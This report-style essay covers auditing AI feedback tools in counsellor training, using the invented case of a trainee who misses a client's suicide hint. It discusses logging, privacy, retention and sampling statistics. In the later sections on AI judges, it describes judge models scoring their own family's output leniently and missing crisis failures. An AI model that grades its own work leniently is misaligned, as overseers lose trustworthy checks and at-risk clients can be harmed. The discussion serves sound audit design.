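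Trainees also seem to pick up the content of the examples they see. In the study of 94 novices, participants who saw more AI alternatives with strong empathy showed more empathy in the final conversation, even after Louie and colleagues accounted for their empathy at the start. There was no clear link for reflections or questions. Participants were not randomly assigned to see more good examples, so something else about them may explain the link. If the examples did cause the change, trainees could presumably learn from poor examples in the same way. In the tissue-sample experiments by Vicente and Matute, some people kept repeating an AI's mistake after they had stopped using the AI.

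One participant worried about becoming an "off the shelf counselor" who relied on the AI's style instead of their own. A shared style isn't necessarily bad for clients, and a novice's own style may be worse. But it becomes dangerous when the AI's standard reply omits something important, because every trainee who learns that reply will omit it too.

Bad habits may fade as well as good ones, and without longer studies it would be inconsistent to assume that only the harmful effects last. But fading is less reassuring when a trainee never practised a skill in the first place. Paul could miss Denise's hint even if he remembered no bad advice, because he never practised asking about suicide and came away thinking he was ready.

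### Dependence and loss of skill

A trainee may also become able to work well only with the tool's help. Gavazzi (2026), in *The Illusion of Competence*, argues that psychologists who consult AI before thinking through a case can lose the ability to do so alone. His example is an invented psychologist, Dr. Mendez, who at first uses AI occasionally but eventually only revises its ideas. Her written work still looks competent, so neither she nor her clients notice the change. Gavazzi recommends that clinicians form their own view first and then use AI to look for what they missed.

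His article is an argument about qualified psychologists and contains no data on trainees. Its warning about lost skill draws on wider research into how people work with AI. The danger is somewhat different for trainees, because someone who has never assessed a suicidal client alone may fail to develop that skill rather than lose it.

Direct evidence from counselling is limited but mildly encouraging for after-the-fact feedback. In both the CARE and ClientBot experiments, the feedback group worked without help at the end and did no worse than the comparison group. But some CARE users felt less secure when they could no longer check their replies. This might have been ordinary nerves, or an early sign of dependence that a single session was too short to reveal.

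Live suggestions are a greater concern because the tool does part of the work. Louie and colleagues cite studies in which such suggestions distracted learners and encouraged over-reliance, and some learners did worse once the AI was gone. They do not identify any of those learners as counsellors. HAILEY's 19.6% gain in empathy was measured in replies that peer supporters wrote with the tool available, so it doesn't show whether they became more empathetic without it. A deployer that wants to train people with live suggestions should therefore measure how well trainees do without the suggestions.

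### Testing trainees without the tool

A programme can test whether trainees have improved by keeping assessment separate from practice, as Louie and colleagues recommend after the California trial. Each trainee could hold a ten-minute conversation with an actor, without AI help, before the course, at the end and two months later. Two supervisors would rate the recordings without knowing when each was made or how the trainee had practised. At least one conversation should contain a hint of danger, and the supervisors should record separately whether the trainee asked about it.

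The programme also needs a comparison group that spends the same time on something else, such as watching videos or doing role-plays with classmates. Otherwise staff can't tell whether trainees improved because of the tool or because they were taking a course. If every trainee is to have the tool eventually, the comparison group can start using it after the last assessment.

One class is too small to show whether using the advice makes trainees better counsellors. With 12 trainees in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a very large effect (a *d* of about 1.2). A programme could combine results from several years' classes or run the test jointly with other programmes. Until then, a supervisor can still learn what to teach next from a single recording, for example one in which the tool gives a trainee high scores but the trainee misses a clear hint that the client is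 considering suicide.

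## What should be logged, and who may see it?

A supervisor may hear a trainee miss a hint of suicide and then find that the tool praised the trainee's reply. The model may have failed to detect the hint, the transcript may have omitted it, or the developer may have changed the tool's instructions the week before. The supervisor can find out which of these happened only if the deployer stored the relevant details at the time. The log that Chaszczewicz and colleagues propose would store the advice to Paul, but might omit what Denise said.

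### One complete record

Hospitals also have to decide what to log when they use medical AI. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record that software creates each time someone uses an AI model. Its nine fields cover the time and a record number, the model, the user, the patient, the input, the model's intermediate steps, the output that people see, what happened afterwards, and any user feedback.

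A trial in an intensive care unit in Bern shows why the input matters. An AI system there estimated each patient's risk of circulatory or respiratory failure. Among patients who got worse within the next eight hours, the average estimate was 0.18 when the last blood test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors could have taken the low figure to mean low risk. The researchers found the fault because the log let them compare each estimate with the age of the data behind it.

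The record below applies this idea to Paul's practice session. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 19:42 | Did this happen before or after a change to the tool? |
| Trainee | T-0417 | Has this person had other bad advice, and whom should the programme contact? |
| Scenario | Denise, version 4; simulated client; script includes a hint of suicide | Was the client real, and what should the trainee have noticed? |
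| Conversation so far | All 11 messages, ending with Denise's remark that it might be easier for her sister if she "just wasn't around" and Paul's reassurance | What information did the tool have? |
| Model and prompt version | Feedback model 2.3, prompt 14, settings 6 | Which version produced the advice, and who else used it? |
| Full output | Reply needs improvement. Goal: help Denise feel understood. Work on validation and reflections. Alternative: "It sounds as if you feel like a burden, and that must be painful. What is one thing you could do this week to make life easier for your sister?" Internal score: 0.94 | What did the model produce, and did its own scoring detect the fault? |
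| Display | Everything except the score, below a notice to treat the advice only as a suggestion | What did the trainee see? |
| Trainee's decision | Edited: kept the first sentence of the alternative, dropped the question | Which parts of the advice did the trainee adopt? |
| Flags | None from the trainee or the software | Did anyone notice a problem at the time? |
| Supervisor's action | 24 March: marked a serious omission (no question about suicide), had a correction sent to T-0417, reported the fault to the developer | What did the programme do, and how long did it take? |

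The name of a model is not enough to identify a version, because a small edit to the prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can change the advice. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, recommend recording the prompt, the settings that control how long and varied the answers are, and who approved each change and why. A programme can keep these details in one dated list of versions and have each record refer to it.

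The log should contain the advice itself, even if the deployer still has the model, because a model can give different advice when someone runs it again. The software should also open the record as soon as it calls the model and add the rest later. As Noori and colleagues point out, this leaves a record even when the model fails. Such a record would matter for a tool like CARE, whose simulated patients stopped replying 44 times in the second California course, 29 of them at the start of a conversation.

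A trainee's rejection of advice doesn't prove that the advice was bad, so an auditor has to interpret it with care. In a Vietnamese hospital that tested MedLog, clinicians dismissed or doubted five alerts about one tetanus patient that came less than six hours before the patient reached the most severe stage. A log also doesn't establish causes, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. If Paul's revised reply resembles the alternative, he may have copied it or thought of it himself.

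### Why everyone should use the same installation

An auditor can read such a record only if the deployer has it. With central hosting, all trainees use one installation, which keeps their records in one place. If Paul instead pastes his transcript into his own chatbot account, the helpline has no record to audit and doesn't know that he asked for advice, which model answered or what he did next. He could forward the conversation, but he would first have to suspect that something was wrong with it.

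Supervisors may not know whether their trainees do this. *AI Use in Psychotherapy Teaching and Training* (Vaida and Asif, 2026) reports a survey of psychotherapy tutors for trainee psychiatrists in England. Nine of the 16 who answered were unsure whether their trainees used AI. In a companion survey of trainees in one health trust, only two of the 14 who answered had used AI in their psychotherapy training, but the uses they reported included writing up sessions (Asif and Vaida, 2026). These samples are very small, but if even one trainee writes up a session in a personal account, the trust can neither check nor delete the patient notes stored there.

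Central hosting doesn't require the deployer to run the model itself. The deployer's software can send the conversation to a commercial model through an API, which lets one program use another, and save a record on its own server at the same time. Noori and colleagues suggest capturing records at this point because it requires no change to the model.

A deployer cannot rely on the provider's logs in place of its own. OpenAI's audit logs for its API record administrative events, such as changes to users and access keys, but not prompts or answers. A separate compliance service for OpenAI's enterprise customers keeps logs for only 30 days, so a customer that wants them for longer has to keep downloading them. Without those downloads, a reviewer who first looked after five weeks would not find Paul's session.

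### Self-hosted and commercial models

A deployer that runs its own model decides when to change it, and can keep the old version to test again on Denise's words a year later. With a commercial model, the provider sets the timetable. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on July 20, 2026 that it would remove several older voice and transcription models, including gpt-realtime, on January 20, 2027. In *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the newer generation skipped steps in scripted conversations. One complaint proves little, but if a simulated client skipped a scripted hint of suicide, trainees would no longer practise responding to it. An auditor would need the date of the switch to work out which trainees had missed that practice.

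Data retention also differs. A self-hosted model leaves no copy with an AI company. OpenAI doesn't train its models on API data unless the customer agrees, but by default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days, and longer in some cases. Terms can also depend on the model, so a deployer has to check them again whenever it changes models. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported that Anthropic required 30 days' retention from business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping customers' data. Zero retention by the provider doesn't weaken the audit as long as the deployer keeps its own log.

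Self-hosting lets the deployer control who can open the records, but also makes it responsible for protecting them. A volunteer helpline with no technical staff may do this worse than a large provider. I would favour such a helpline using a commercial model with the shortest retention period on offer and keeping a small log of its own, managed by someone who knows how to secure it.

### What the California programme stored

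CARE used both a self-hosted model and OpenAI's models. Converse and colleagues describe keeping transcripts and feedback in a database on a private server rented from Amazon Web Services. The self-hosted model, which gave the feedback, processed each transcript on a temporary cloud service that did not retain it. In the second course, students' speech went to OpenAI, whose models played the patients and transcribed the conversation. The team set a three-year limit on keeping recordings and transcripts, to allow time to finish its analyses. It promised not to publish the transcripts or use them to train AI therapists, and it opted out of letting OpenAI train on them. OpenAI could still keep abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days.

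In the first course, the team told students that CARE's model was "entirely self-hosted" and did not rely on commercial AI services. That was true of the feedback model, but CARE also sent transcripts of the students' role-plays to OpenAI's GPT-4o to work out which speaker was the therapist. A student who read only the team's assurance could easily have concluded that no AI company would receive the conversation. A deployer can avoid this misunderstanding by listing every company that receives any part of a session and what each one keeps.

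The stored data helped to identify technical faults. The logs of the second course contained 93 cases in which a speaker was missing from the transcript. In the survey, 10 of 25 students said that transcripts were inaccurate, but this figure doesn't show how often errors occurred. Nobody systematically reviewed the sessions for harmful content. No student reported any from the simulated patients, but Converse and colleagues say they cannot confirm that there was none.

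### Trainees' privacy

The details that let an auditor judge the tool also expose the trainee. Paul's record shows that he reassured someone who may have been suicidal. He could reasonably fear that this would come up in a reference or a complaint years later.

In the survey at the end of the second course, 14 of 25 California students were concerned about how the research team used their data, and 12 felt that it would be used to build an AI therapist. The survey offered these concerns as boxes to tick, which probably raised the numbers. The team had already explained its protections in class and in writing, so explanation alone had not removed the concerns. In the first course, privacy was among the most common reasons students gave for not using CARE at all.

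Trainees can also fear how their teachers will use session data. In *Using AI-Supported Supervision in a University Telemental Health Training Clinic*, Sheperis and Sadeh-Sharvit describe the introduction of an AI platform at Palo Alto University's online clinic. Trainees worried that the platform's session data would be "weaponized against them", and some supervisors worried that their views would count for less. Donna Sheperis, who directs the clinic, told the platform's vendor, Eleos Health, that staff explained what the data was for and that she never heard the trainees' objection again. The explanation may have reassured them, but trainees who need the clinic to qualify also have good reason to stop objecting even if they are still worried.

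Being watched could make trainees more careful, or it could make them avoid difficult clients and copy the tool's wording to keep a clean record. In the second case, the log would show fewer mistakes while the trainees learned less. Neither programme compared logged with unlogged practice, so nobody knows which effect is stronger. I suspect it depends mostly on whether the person who reads the log also grades the trainees.

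Auditing the tool and grading the trainee are easy to separate in principle, but harder to separate in small programmes. In the California course, the instructor did not know which students had kept their data out of the research, which protected those students from pressure. But the teaching assistant who commented on practice transcripts was also a lead author on the study. The assistant asked students individually before posting comments that named them for the class to read.

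A programme with few staff could swap auditors with another programme. It could also grade only the separate test conversations described earlier, and promise that practice logs will never count towards a mark. However, if an auditor sees a trainee who is about to meet clients repeatedly miss hints of suicide, the auditor has to tell the supervisor. Trainees should hear about this exception before their first session, and it should lead to more teaching, not a lower grade.

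Pseudonyms make the separation easier. The auditor sees T-0417 instead of Paul's name, and an administrator who doesn't teach keeps the list that links the two. Removing the link altogether would protect him better, but then nobody could warn him that he had learned from bad advice. In a class of twelve, a teacher may still recognise someone by a favourite phrase or by voice, which is a good reason to give auditors transcripts and keep the audio only long enough to correct them.

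The plan below is for practice with simulated clients. The periods are only examples, and the law or professional rules may require others.

| What the programme keeps | Who may open it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | The trainee, and a technician if someone reports a transcript error | 30 days |
| Records of conversations, advice and decisions, under pseudonyms | The trainee and the auditor | Until three months after the course |
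| List of names and pseudonyms | One administrator who neither teaches nor grades | Until three months after the course |
| List of who opened which record | The trainee concerned, and whoever oversees the auditor | Two years |
| Number of faults found in each version of the tool | Anyone, including the developer | As long as the tool is in use |

Supervisors are deliberately left out of the second row because they see a practice session only if the trainee brings it to supervision, which Paul should be free to do. The developer doesn't need access to the database. To correct the fault, it needs only the exchange with Denise and the version numbers, with Paul's pseudonym removed.

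However long a programme keeps its records, the auditor has to read the sample before they are deleted. A programme that faces a complaint may be tempted to alter its records, so Ojewale and colleagues recommend a log that people can add to but cannot secretly change. Each entry contains a hash, a short code that the software calculates from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. Anyone who alters or removes an old entry breaks this chain of hashes, so routine deletion can conflict with protection against tampering.

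If the chained entries contained Paul's words, deleting them lawfully would also break the chain. The programme can instead chain only hashes and short summaries, and keep the transcripts in a separate store with stricter access. Ojewale and colleagues also describe this arrangement. Deleting a transcript then leaves the chain intact, so an auditor can still see that a record existed on 3 March but can no longer see what Paul said.

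### Sessions with real clients

When the client is real, most of the private information in the log is about the client. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in a University Counseling Clinic* (Sheperis, Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the Palo Alto clinic's use of its AI platform in 175 sessions, in which 13 trainees saw 93 clients. The software tracked the trainees' techniques, how much each person talked, the themes of the conversation and changes in clients' symptoms. Giving the trainees pseudonyms would not have protected the clients.

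The most frequent technique was validation, at 97.6%. The trainees may have validated their clients that consistently, or the software may have counted any sympathetic remark. To find out, someone has to read the passages it labelled. Sheperis told Eleos Health that she clicks on a technique, reads that part of the transcript and may watch the video. This makes the labels easy to check, but it also takes the reader straight to the most private parts of a session. A supervisor has good reason to read these because they are responsible for the client's care, while an engineer who wants to improve the software has a much weaker reason.

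The clinic says it obtained consent from all clients. Eleos Health states on its website that consent is necessary only when sessions are recorded. I think clients should have a say even when the software keeps no recording, because they can't see it working. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a 2026 review, compares such software with a human observer, whom a therapist can introduce and a patient can get used to. The review also reports that patients are willing to share anonymised data for research but worry about it reaching insurers or technology companies. That worry is relevant here because Palo Alto University identifies Sadeh-Sharvit, one of the evaluation's authors, as Eleos Health's chief clinical officer. When a vendor's staff help to evaluate its product, clients should know whether those staff can see their sessions.

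Younger clients are not necessarily more relaxed about this. *I Don't Trust AI*, a 2026 interview study of college-aged counselling clients, found that familiarity with AI did not lead them to accept it in therapy and that they had persistent, intense concerns about privacy.

Clients who agree to see a trainee have not necessarily agreed to have software analyse the session, and a clinic should ask them separately about AI feedback for the trainee, audits of the tool, research, and product development. Clients who refuse any of these should receive the same care, so the clinic needs a way to supervise their sessions without the software. On a text helpline, someone in Denise's position may be too distressed to weigh four questions. The helpline could tell her in one line that software assists the volunteer, offer a conversation without it, and leave her messages out of research unless she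 agrees later.

Logging should also create fewer copies of health information. Noori and colleagues suggest that a log can refer to clinical data instead of duplicating it. An entry would then point to a few minutes of a particular session, and the recording would stay in the clinic's record system under that system's access rules. If the clinic later deletes the recording, no copy remains in the training log, but the auditor can no longer check the advice against what the client said.

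The client's words also describe people who never agreed to be in the log. If Denise were real, her sister would be in it without knowing the conversation had happened. Even with their names removed, a neighbour who knew that Denise had lost her job and moved in could recognise them both. Before an auditor reads the exchange, the clinic could change the job and change the sister to a cousin, but it would have to leave "just wasn't around" exactly as Denise said it.

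## How can logs be audited for harmful or faulty advice?

A log can protect people only if someone reads it. In the California programme, the team used its log to count technical faults but did not systematically review the content, so it can't rule out that some of that content was harmful.

### A log without an audit

Converse and colleagues studied two courses that lasted 16 weeks in all. In the first, students could compare CARE's feedback on their role-plays with feedback from their partner. In the second, they practised with CARE's simulated patients and with Skillsetter, the platform for the programme's video exercises. CARE was compulsory at first, but students objected, and the staff made it optional in the second week.

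| | First course (6 weeks) | Second course (10 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| What CARE did | Commented on role-plays between classmates | Played patients and commented on the sessions |
| Students who used it | 22 of 29 | 25 of 29 |
| Practice transcripts | 73 | 304 |
| Transcripts with AI feedback | 63 | 248 |

Nine students from the first course rated feedback from CARE and from classmates, and they preferred their classmates' feedback. The typical student found a classmate's comments constructive and helpful "to a great extent" and CARE's "to a moderate extent". Classmates' feedback also scored higher for helping students see what to improve (5.22 out of 6, compared with 4.33), though this difference was barely significant. Students explained that a classmate also notices tone and silence. The nine volunteers may not represent the whole class, and their ratings measure how useful the feedback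 seemed, not how often it was wrong.

Software can count some faults in the logs, including the missing speakers and silent patients described earlier and four transcripts in a non-Latin script. But a database doesn't flag a polite comment that overlooks a hint of suicide.

The teaching assistant read some of the transcripts and commented each week to a few randomly chosen students, after complaints that the AI's feedback was not enough. The article gives the number of students as three in one place and three to five in another. Even five a week for half of the ten-week course would have covered only 25 transcripts, about a tenth of those with AI feedback. The assistant was also reading to teach the students, not to check the tool. One student who liked the extra comments suggested that the class could have analysed some of the AI's feedback together in a forum, which would have been a modest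 audit.

Before the course, the assistant and the instructor, a licensed psychologist, reviewed all 12 simulated patients. Converse and colleagues say that larger programmes, or those without a clinical instructor, would need routine transcript review, automatic flagging of high-risk content or check-ins after sessions.

Reviewing a sample would have been practical. If each of the 248 sessions produced ten comments, the log held about 2,500 pieces of feedback. At three minutes each, a clinician could have read 100 of them in five hours.

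### Deciding what counts as a fault

Auditors need to define problematic advice before they open the log, because otherwise each reviewer will look for something different. Scores for general quality are a poor basis for an audit, since reviewers may score the same session differently. In *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), two licensed practitioners of cognitive behavioural therapy scored 116 simulated sessions. Their agreement on individual skills ranged from 0.23 to 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

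The same project also used four yes-or-no safety flags for therapy chatbots: giving medical opinions or recommending medication, failing to address a crisis, failing to address abuse, and failing to address serious trouble with daily functioning. A programme can adapt these to advice for trainees, as in the example questions below.

| Question for the reviewer | Example of a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Did the client hint at suicide, violence or abuse, and did the feedback fail to mention it? | The tool's comments on Paul's reply to Denise |
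| Could the suggested reply harm a client? | "Tell him tonight that you are leaving," for a woman with a violent partner |
| Did the feedback praise a serious mistake? | "Good reassurance," after a trainee dismisses a client's fear |
| Does the suggested reply repeat the fault that the feedback criticises? | Advice to stop reassuring, followed by more reassurance |
| Does the transcript contain an error that makes the feedback wrong? | The tool criticises the trainee for the client's words |

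Reviewers should copy out the words that justify each "yes" and be able to answer "unsure". Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *CounselBench*, where they asked 100 mental health professionals to evaluate answers to people seeking help. They added "unsure" to the questions on medical advice and factual accuracy after pilot participants hesitated over them.

### Two reviewers and their agreement

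Two clinicians should rate each piece of feedback separately, after reading the conversation up to that point. Clinicians can differ a good deal in strictness. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) asked two independent clinicians whether 50 AI answers to medical questions showed suitable caution when important details were missing. One approved 52% of the answers and the other 70%.

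Simple percentage agreement looks impressive when faults are rare. Suppose that Paul's helpline has two reviewers, who read 200 pieces of feedback:

| | Second reviewer: serious fault | Second reviewer: no serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: serious fault | 4 | 3 |
| First reviewer: no serious fault | 3 | 190 |

They agree on 194 of 200, or 97%. But each flagged only 3.5% of the feedback, so they would agree about 93.2% of the time even if they had flagged it at random. Kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

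kappa = (0.970 − 0.932) ÷ (1 − 0.932) ≈ 0.56

The agreement is only moderate because both reviewers flagged only four of the ten pieces of feedback that at least one of them flagged. Kappa can also look low simply because faults are rare, so Afrasyab reported a second measure. For a small audit, the counts in the table are more useful than either coefficient.

The reviewers should then discuss the six disagreements. If one of them noticed a hint of suicide that the other missed, the fault is real even though only one reviewer caught it. If they disagree about whether a reply was too blunt, they may need to rewrite the question. They should keep their original ratings, because agreement after discussion doesn't show how reliable each reviewer is when reading alone.

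### From a finding to a correction

Auditors should rate the severity of advice by what it could lead to, not by what happened this time. Paul dropped the question about making life easier for the sister, but the next trainee may keep it.

| Severity | Example | What the programme does |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Calls a closed question open | Adds it to the list for the next update |
| Misleading | Praises quick reassurance of a grieving client | Tells the trainees affected within two weeks and corrects the tool |
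| Dangerous | Ignores a hint of suicide | Switches off feedback for that scenario the same day and tells trainees and supervisors |

The auditor then looks for the cause. In Paul's case, the stored transcript includes "just wasn't around", so the transcript did not cause the fault. The auditor next runs the same exchange through the same version of the tool 20 times. If every result leaves out suicide, the tool probably has a gap in its design. If only three do, the fault depends partly on chance, and other trainees may have received better advice in the same situation. Running the exchange through the previous version shows whether an update introduced the problem.

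The correction depends on the answer. If the tool doesn't assess risk at all, the developer could add the kind of danger warning described earlier, since rewording the tool's comments on empathy would not help. Before releasing the change, the developer should test it on Denise's remark, on a few dozen differently worded hints and on ordinary conversations, because trainees will learn to ignore the warning if the tool mentions suicide after every sad sentence. The developer should then keep Denise's exchange in the tests for every later version.

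Other trainees may have received the same advice. The auditor can search the log for everyone who practised with this scenario and this version, read those exchanges and write to each person affected. A message to Paul might say:

> "The tool's feedback on your 3 March practice with Denise left out something important. When she said it might be easier if she 'just wasn't around', she may have been thinking about suicide. The tool should have told you this and advised you to ask her directly, 'Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?' Please practise this conversation again with a trainer before your next shift."

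The message identifies the conversation and includes the missing words, with a request that Paul use them. A general notice that "some feedback may have been inaccurate" would include none of this. The programme should also record whether Paul did the second practice. If Denise had been a real client, someone would have to check on her before addressing Paul's training.

### How many pieces of feedback to read

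Suppose a share *p* of all feedback is faulty. One randomly chosen piece is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent pieces are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.5% of the feedback is faulty, a reviewer who reads 100 pieces has a 39% chance of finding a fault. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer must read about 598 pieces.

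| Share of feedback that is faulty | Chance of finding a fault in 100 pieces | Pieces needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

If the reviewer finds no faults in a sample of *n* pieces, the same formula gives the highest fault rate reasonably compatible with that result, meaning the rate that would produce a clean sample 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 100 clean pieces, the fault rate could still be 3%, which would mean 75 faulty pieces in a log of 2,500.

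These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who recognises only 70% of faults must read about 855 pieces of advice, rather than 598, to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 0.5% of the advice. A programme can estimate the share its reviewers recognise by mixing a few known bad examples into the sample and counting how many they catch.

### Why twelve comments from one session are not twelve samples

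The formula also assumes that one fault doesn't make another more likely, but comments from the same session share a trainee, a client and a transcript. Suppose that the software swaps the two speakers in one session out of 200, which ruins all 12 comments in that session. The share of faulty comments is 0.5%. An auditor who reads all 12 comments in each of 50 sessions has read 600, but has only 50 chances to come across a swapped session:

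1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%

Reading one comment from each of 598 sessions would give the full 95%. Most faults are less tightly clustered than this. Survey statisticians adjust for clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of comments per session and *r* is the correlation between comments in the same session. If *r* is 0.2, 600 comments in groups of 12 contain about as much information as 188 independent ones.

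Sessions can also resemble each other, because many trainees meet the same simulated client. Afrasyab allowed for a similar problem when calculating the uncertainty of the clinicians' ratings, since the 50 answers came from only 33 different prompts. An auditor should therefore pick sessions at random from every scenario and read one randomly chosen comment in each, with the conversation that led to it. The auditor should also read a few complete sessions, because some faults, such as six approved questions in a row, are visible only there.

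A class like California's produces 248 sessions in a course, fewer than 598. Reading them all would show exactly what happened in those sessions, but would reveal little about faults that affect one session in a thousand. Programmes that use the same version of a tool can pool their counts through the developer without exchanging transcripts.

### Where to look beyond the random sample

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find faults that occur mainly in rare situations. Suppose that 100 of the 2,500 pieces of feedback follow a hint of suicide or abuse, and ten of those ignore it. Only 0.4% of all the feedback has this fault, so a random sample of 100 has about a one in three chance of including at least one of the ten. If the auditor instead reads 30 pieces chosen at random from the 100 that follow such a hint, the chance is more than 95%.

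An auditor can easily find the exchanges in which a simulated client hints at danger, because the script records where the hints are. For real clients, the auditor has to search what the client said. The tool's own scores are a poor guide because they can miss the same dangers as its advice.

Feedback that trainees have flagged or rejected also deserves a look. Some of it will be good advice that a trainee disliked, which is worth knowing as well. But flags can't replace the random sample, because nobody flags a fault they haven't noticed. A monthly plan might look like this:

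| Sample | Number of exchanges | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one per session | 100 | Estimating how common faults are and finding unexpected ones |
| Hints of suicide, violence or abuse | 40 | Checking the most dangerous situations |
| Flagged by trainees | All (perhaps 10) | Answering trainees and finding visible errors |
| Rejected by trainees | 20 | Separating bad advice from good advice that trainees dislike |

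At three minutes each, 170 exchanges take each reviewer eight and a half hours. By comparison, the California assistant spent one to two hours a week reviewing and writing feedback. The programme should report the samples separately, because finding four faults in the 40 risky exchanges wouldn't mean that 10% of all feedback is faulty.

### Can software do the first reading?

Software can read every session, which small programmes cannot afford to have clinicians do. *CounselReflect* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a free toolkit that scores mental health conversations and links the scores to the passages they are based on. The toolkit has 12 measures based on specialised models, covering areas such as empathy, reflections, emotions, toxic language and factual accuracy. A general language model scores another 69 measures using written guides, and users can add their own.

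Li and colleagues report in *CounselReflect* that the specialised models' accuracy ranges from 57% for identifying support strategies to 92% for one part of empathy. However, the F1 score for that part of empathy, averaged over its categories, is only 0.56. A model can reach high accuracy by doing well on common categories while doing badly on rare ones. Serious faults are rare, so a model with high accuracy could still miss many of them.

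Twenty users and six mental health professionals rated the toolkit favourably for satisfaction and trust, and the professionals saw it as a way for trainees to review a session before supervision. But the study did not compare the toolkit's rubric scores with expert ratings, so it doesn't show how often the toolkit would be right in an audit. Li and colleagues warn that the scores can change with the model, its version and the prompt.

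The *CounselReflect* toolkit scores what counsellors say, not the advice they receive, so it would need some adapting for Paul's case. The auditor would have to replace Paul's reply with the AI tool's suggestion and add a custom question, such as "Does this reply ask about suicide after the client hints at it?"

### What high agreement can hide

*Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment in Motivational Interviewing* (Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with separate AI models for the student, the patient, the scoring and the feedback. The scoring model rates how closely a session follows motivational interviewing or cognitive behavioural therapy. Sixteen people scored ten sessions of each kind, and the model's ratings agreed closely with their average (0.959 and 0.934, where 1 is perfect agreement).

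The human raters were a weaker benchmark than those figures suggest. Three were physicians with relevant experience, the other 13 came from an online recruitment site, and none had been formally calibrated as raters. Averaging the ratings of 16 people removes much of their individual error, so agreement with the average tends to be high. When Kamaleddin and colleagues compared each person with the average of the others, the typical agreement was 0.944 and 0.877. The evaluator therefore did about as well as another human rater would, on short artificial sessions that differed sharply in quality.

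A second test used 133 transcripts of counselling videos, 110 labelled "high quality" and 23 labelled "low quality". The evaluator classified 91.7% correctly, but labelling every session "high quality" would have been correct for 82.7%. The published figures imply that the evaluator missed about five of the 23 low-quality sessions, which are the ones an auditor wants to find. The labels came from information about the videos rather than expert ratings, so some may have been wrong.

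Neither test covered harmful advice. Kamaleddin and colleagues did not count unsafe recommendations, and no independent experts checked the feedback their system generated. A counsellor can follow motivational interviewing closely and still miss a hint that a client is suicidal.

*SycoEval-EM* (2026) gives an example of AI judges agreeing closely with physicians while missing one type of response. Three AI judges and two physicians classified how chatbots responded to simulated emergency patients. The judges' majority vote matched each physician's classification of whether the chatbot gave in to the patient with a kappa of at least 0.936. But the judges did not label any of the 95 conversations as avoidance, while one physician used that label for 5.3% and the other for 10.5%.

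### When a model misses its own kind of error

If a developer uses the same model to write advice and check it, the model may score its own advice too generously. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 3,000 messages that models from the same companies had written in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Google's judge gave messages from its own family 4.14 out of 5, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. The OpenAI and Anthropic judges were slightly harsher on their own families' messages, so models don't always favour their own family.

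Google's judge also marked only 9.7% of replies to people in crisis as failures, compared with 30.8% for Anthropic's. Ratings by a single psychologist suggested that Google's judge was much too lenient, but the psychologist had helped to design the test, and Keeman and Keeman were also presenting a judge of their own. However, Afrasyab also found signs of favouritism in a newer set of models, all four of which approved more answers than the stricter clinician did.

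In *CounselBench*, Li and colleagues compared nine AI judges with human experts. Most of the judges missed every sentence that at least two experts had marked as toxic or factually wrong. In a second test, with definitions and examples of each fault, the best judge reached an F1 score of only 0.50.

AI judges can be stricter than clinicians. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of AI judges scored clinical safety almost a full point lower than clinicians did. A deployer has to check its judge against human ratings to know whether it is too strict, which wastes reviewers' time, or too lenient, which lets faults through.

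The three judges in *aipsy-judge* agreed well on whether a conversation contained a crisis that might need a human (an alpha of 0.80), and they tended to err on the side of flagging one. They agreed least on empathy (0.24). Software therefore seems better suited to finding exchanges where a client may be at risk than to deciding whether the advice was good enough, which the clinician can judge.

If a programme uses several AI judges, a flag from any one of them should be enough to send an exchange to a person. Averaging their scores would let a lenient judge cancel out a correct warning. At least one judge should come from a different model family than the coaching tool, though models from different families can still miss the same errors.

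The random sample shows roughly how much the software misses, provided that the software plays no part in choosing it. Suppose the software flags 150 of 2,500 pieces of feedback, and reviewers confirm 30 serious faults among them. They also read 300 of the 2,350 unflagged pieces and find three more serious faults. At that rate, the unflagged pieces contain about 24, so the software caught about 30 of 54. The estimate is rough, since three faults in 300 could mean anywhere from about 5 to 68 missed faults. But reviewers who read only the flagged feedback would find 30 faults and not know that there were more.

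### How many trainees see the advice first

Even a perfect audit happens after the trainee has read the advice. A hypothetical platform trains 120 new volunteers a week, each of whom does one session. An update makes the tool ignore hints of danger in one session out of 40, so three volunteers a week receive dangerous feedback. The table compares three audit schedules that require the same amount of reading over time.

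| Review | Sessions read each time | Chance that one review finds the fault | Volunteers affected before discovery, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 40 | 64% | 5 |
| Every four weeks | 160 | 98% | 12 |
| Once, after ten weeks | 400 | Over 99% | 30 |

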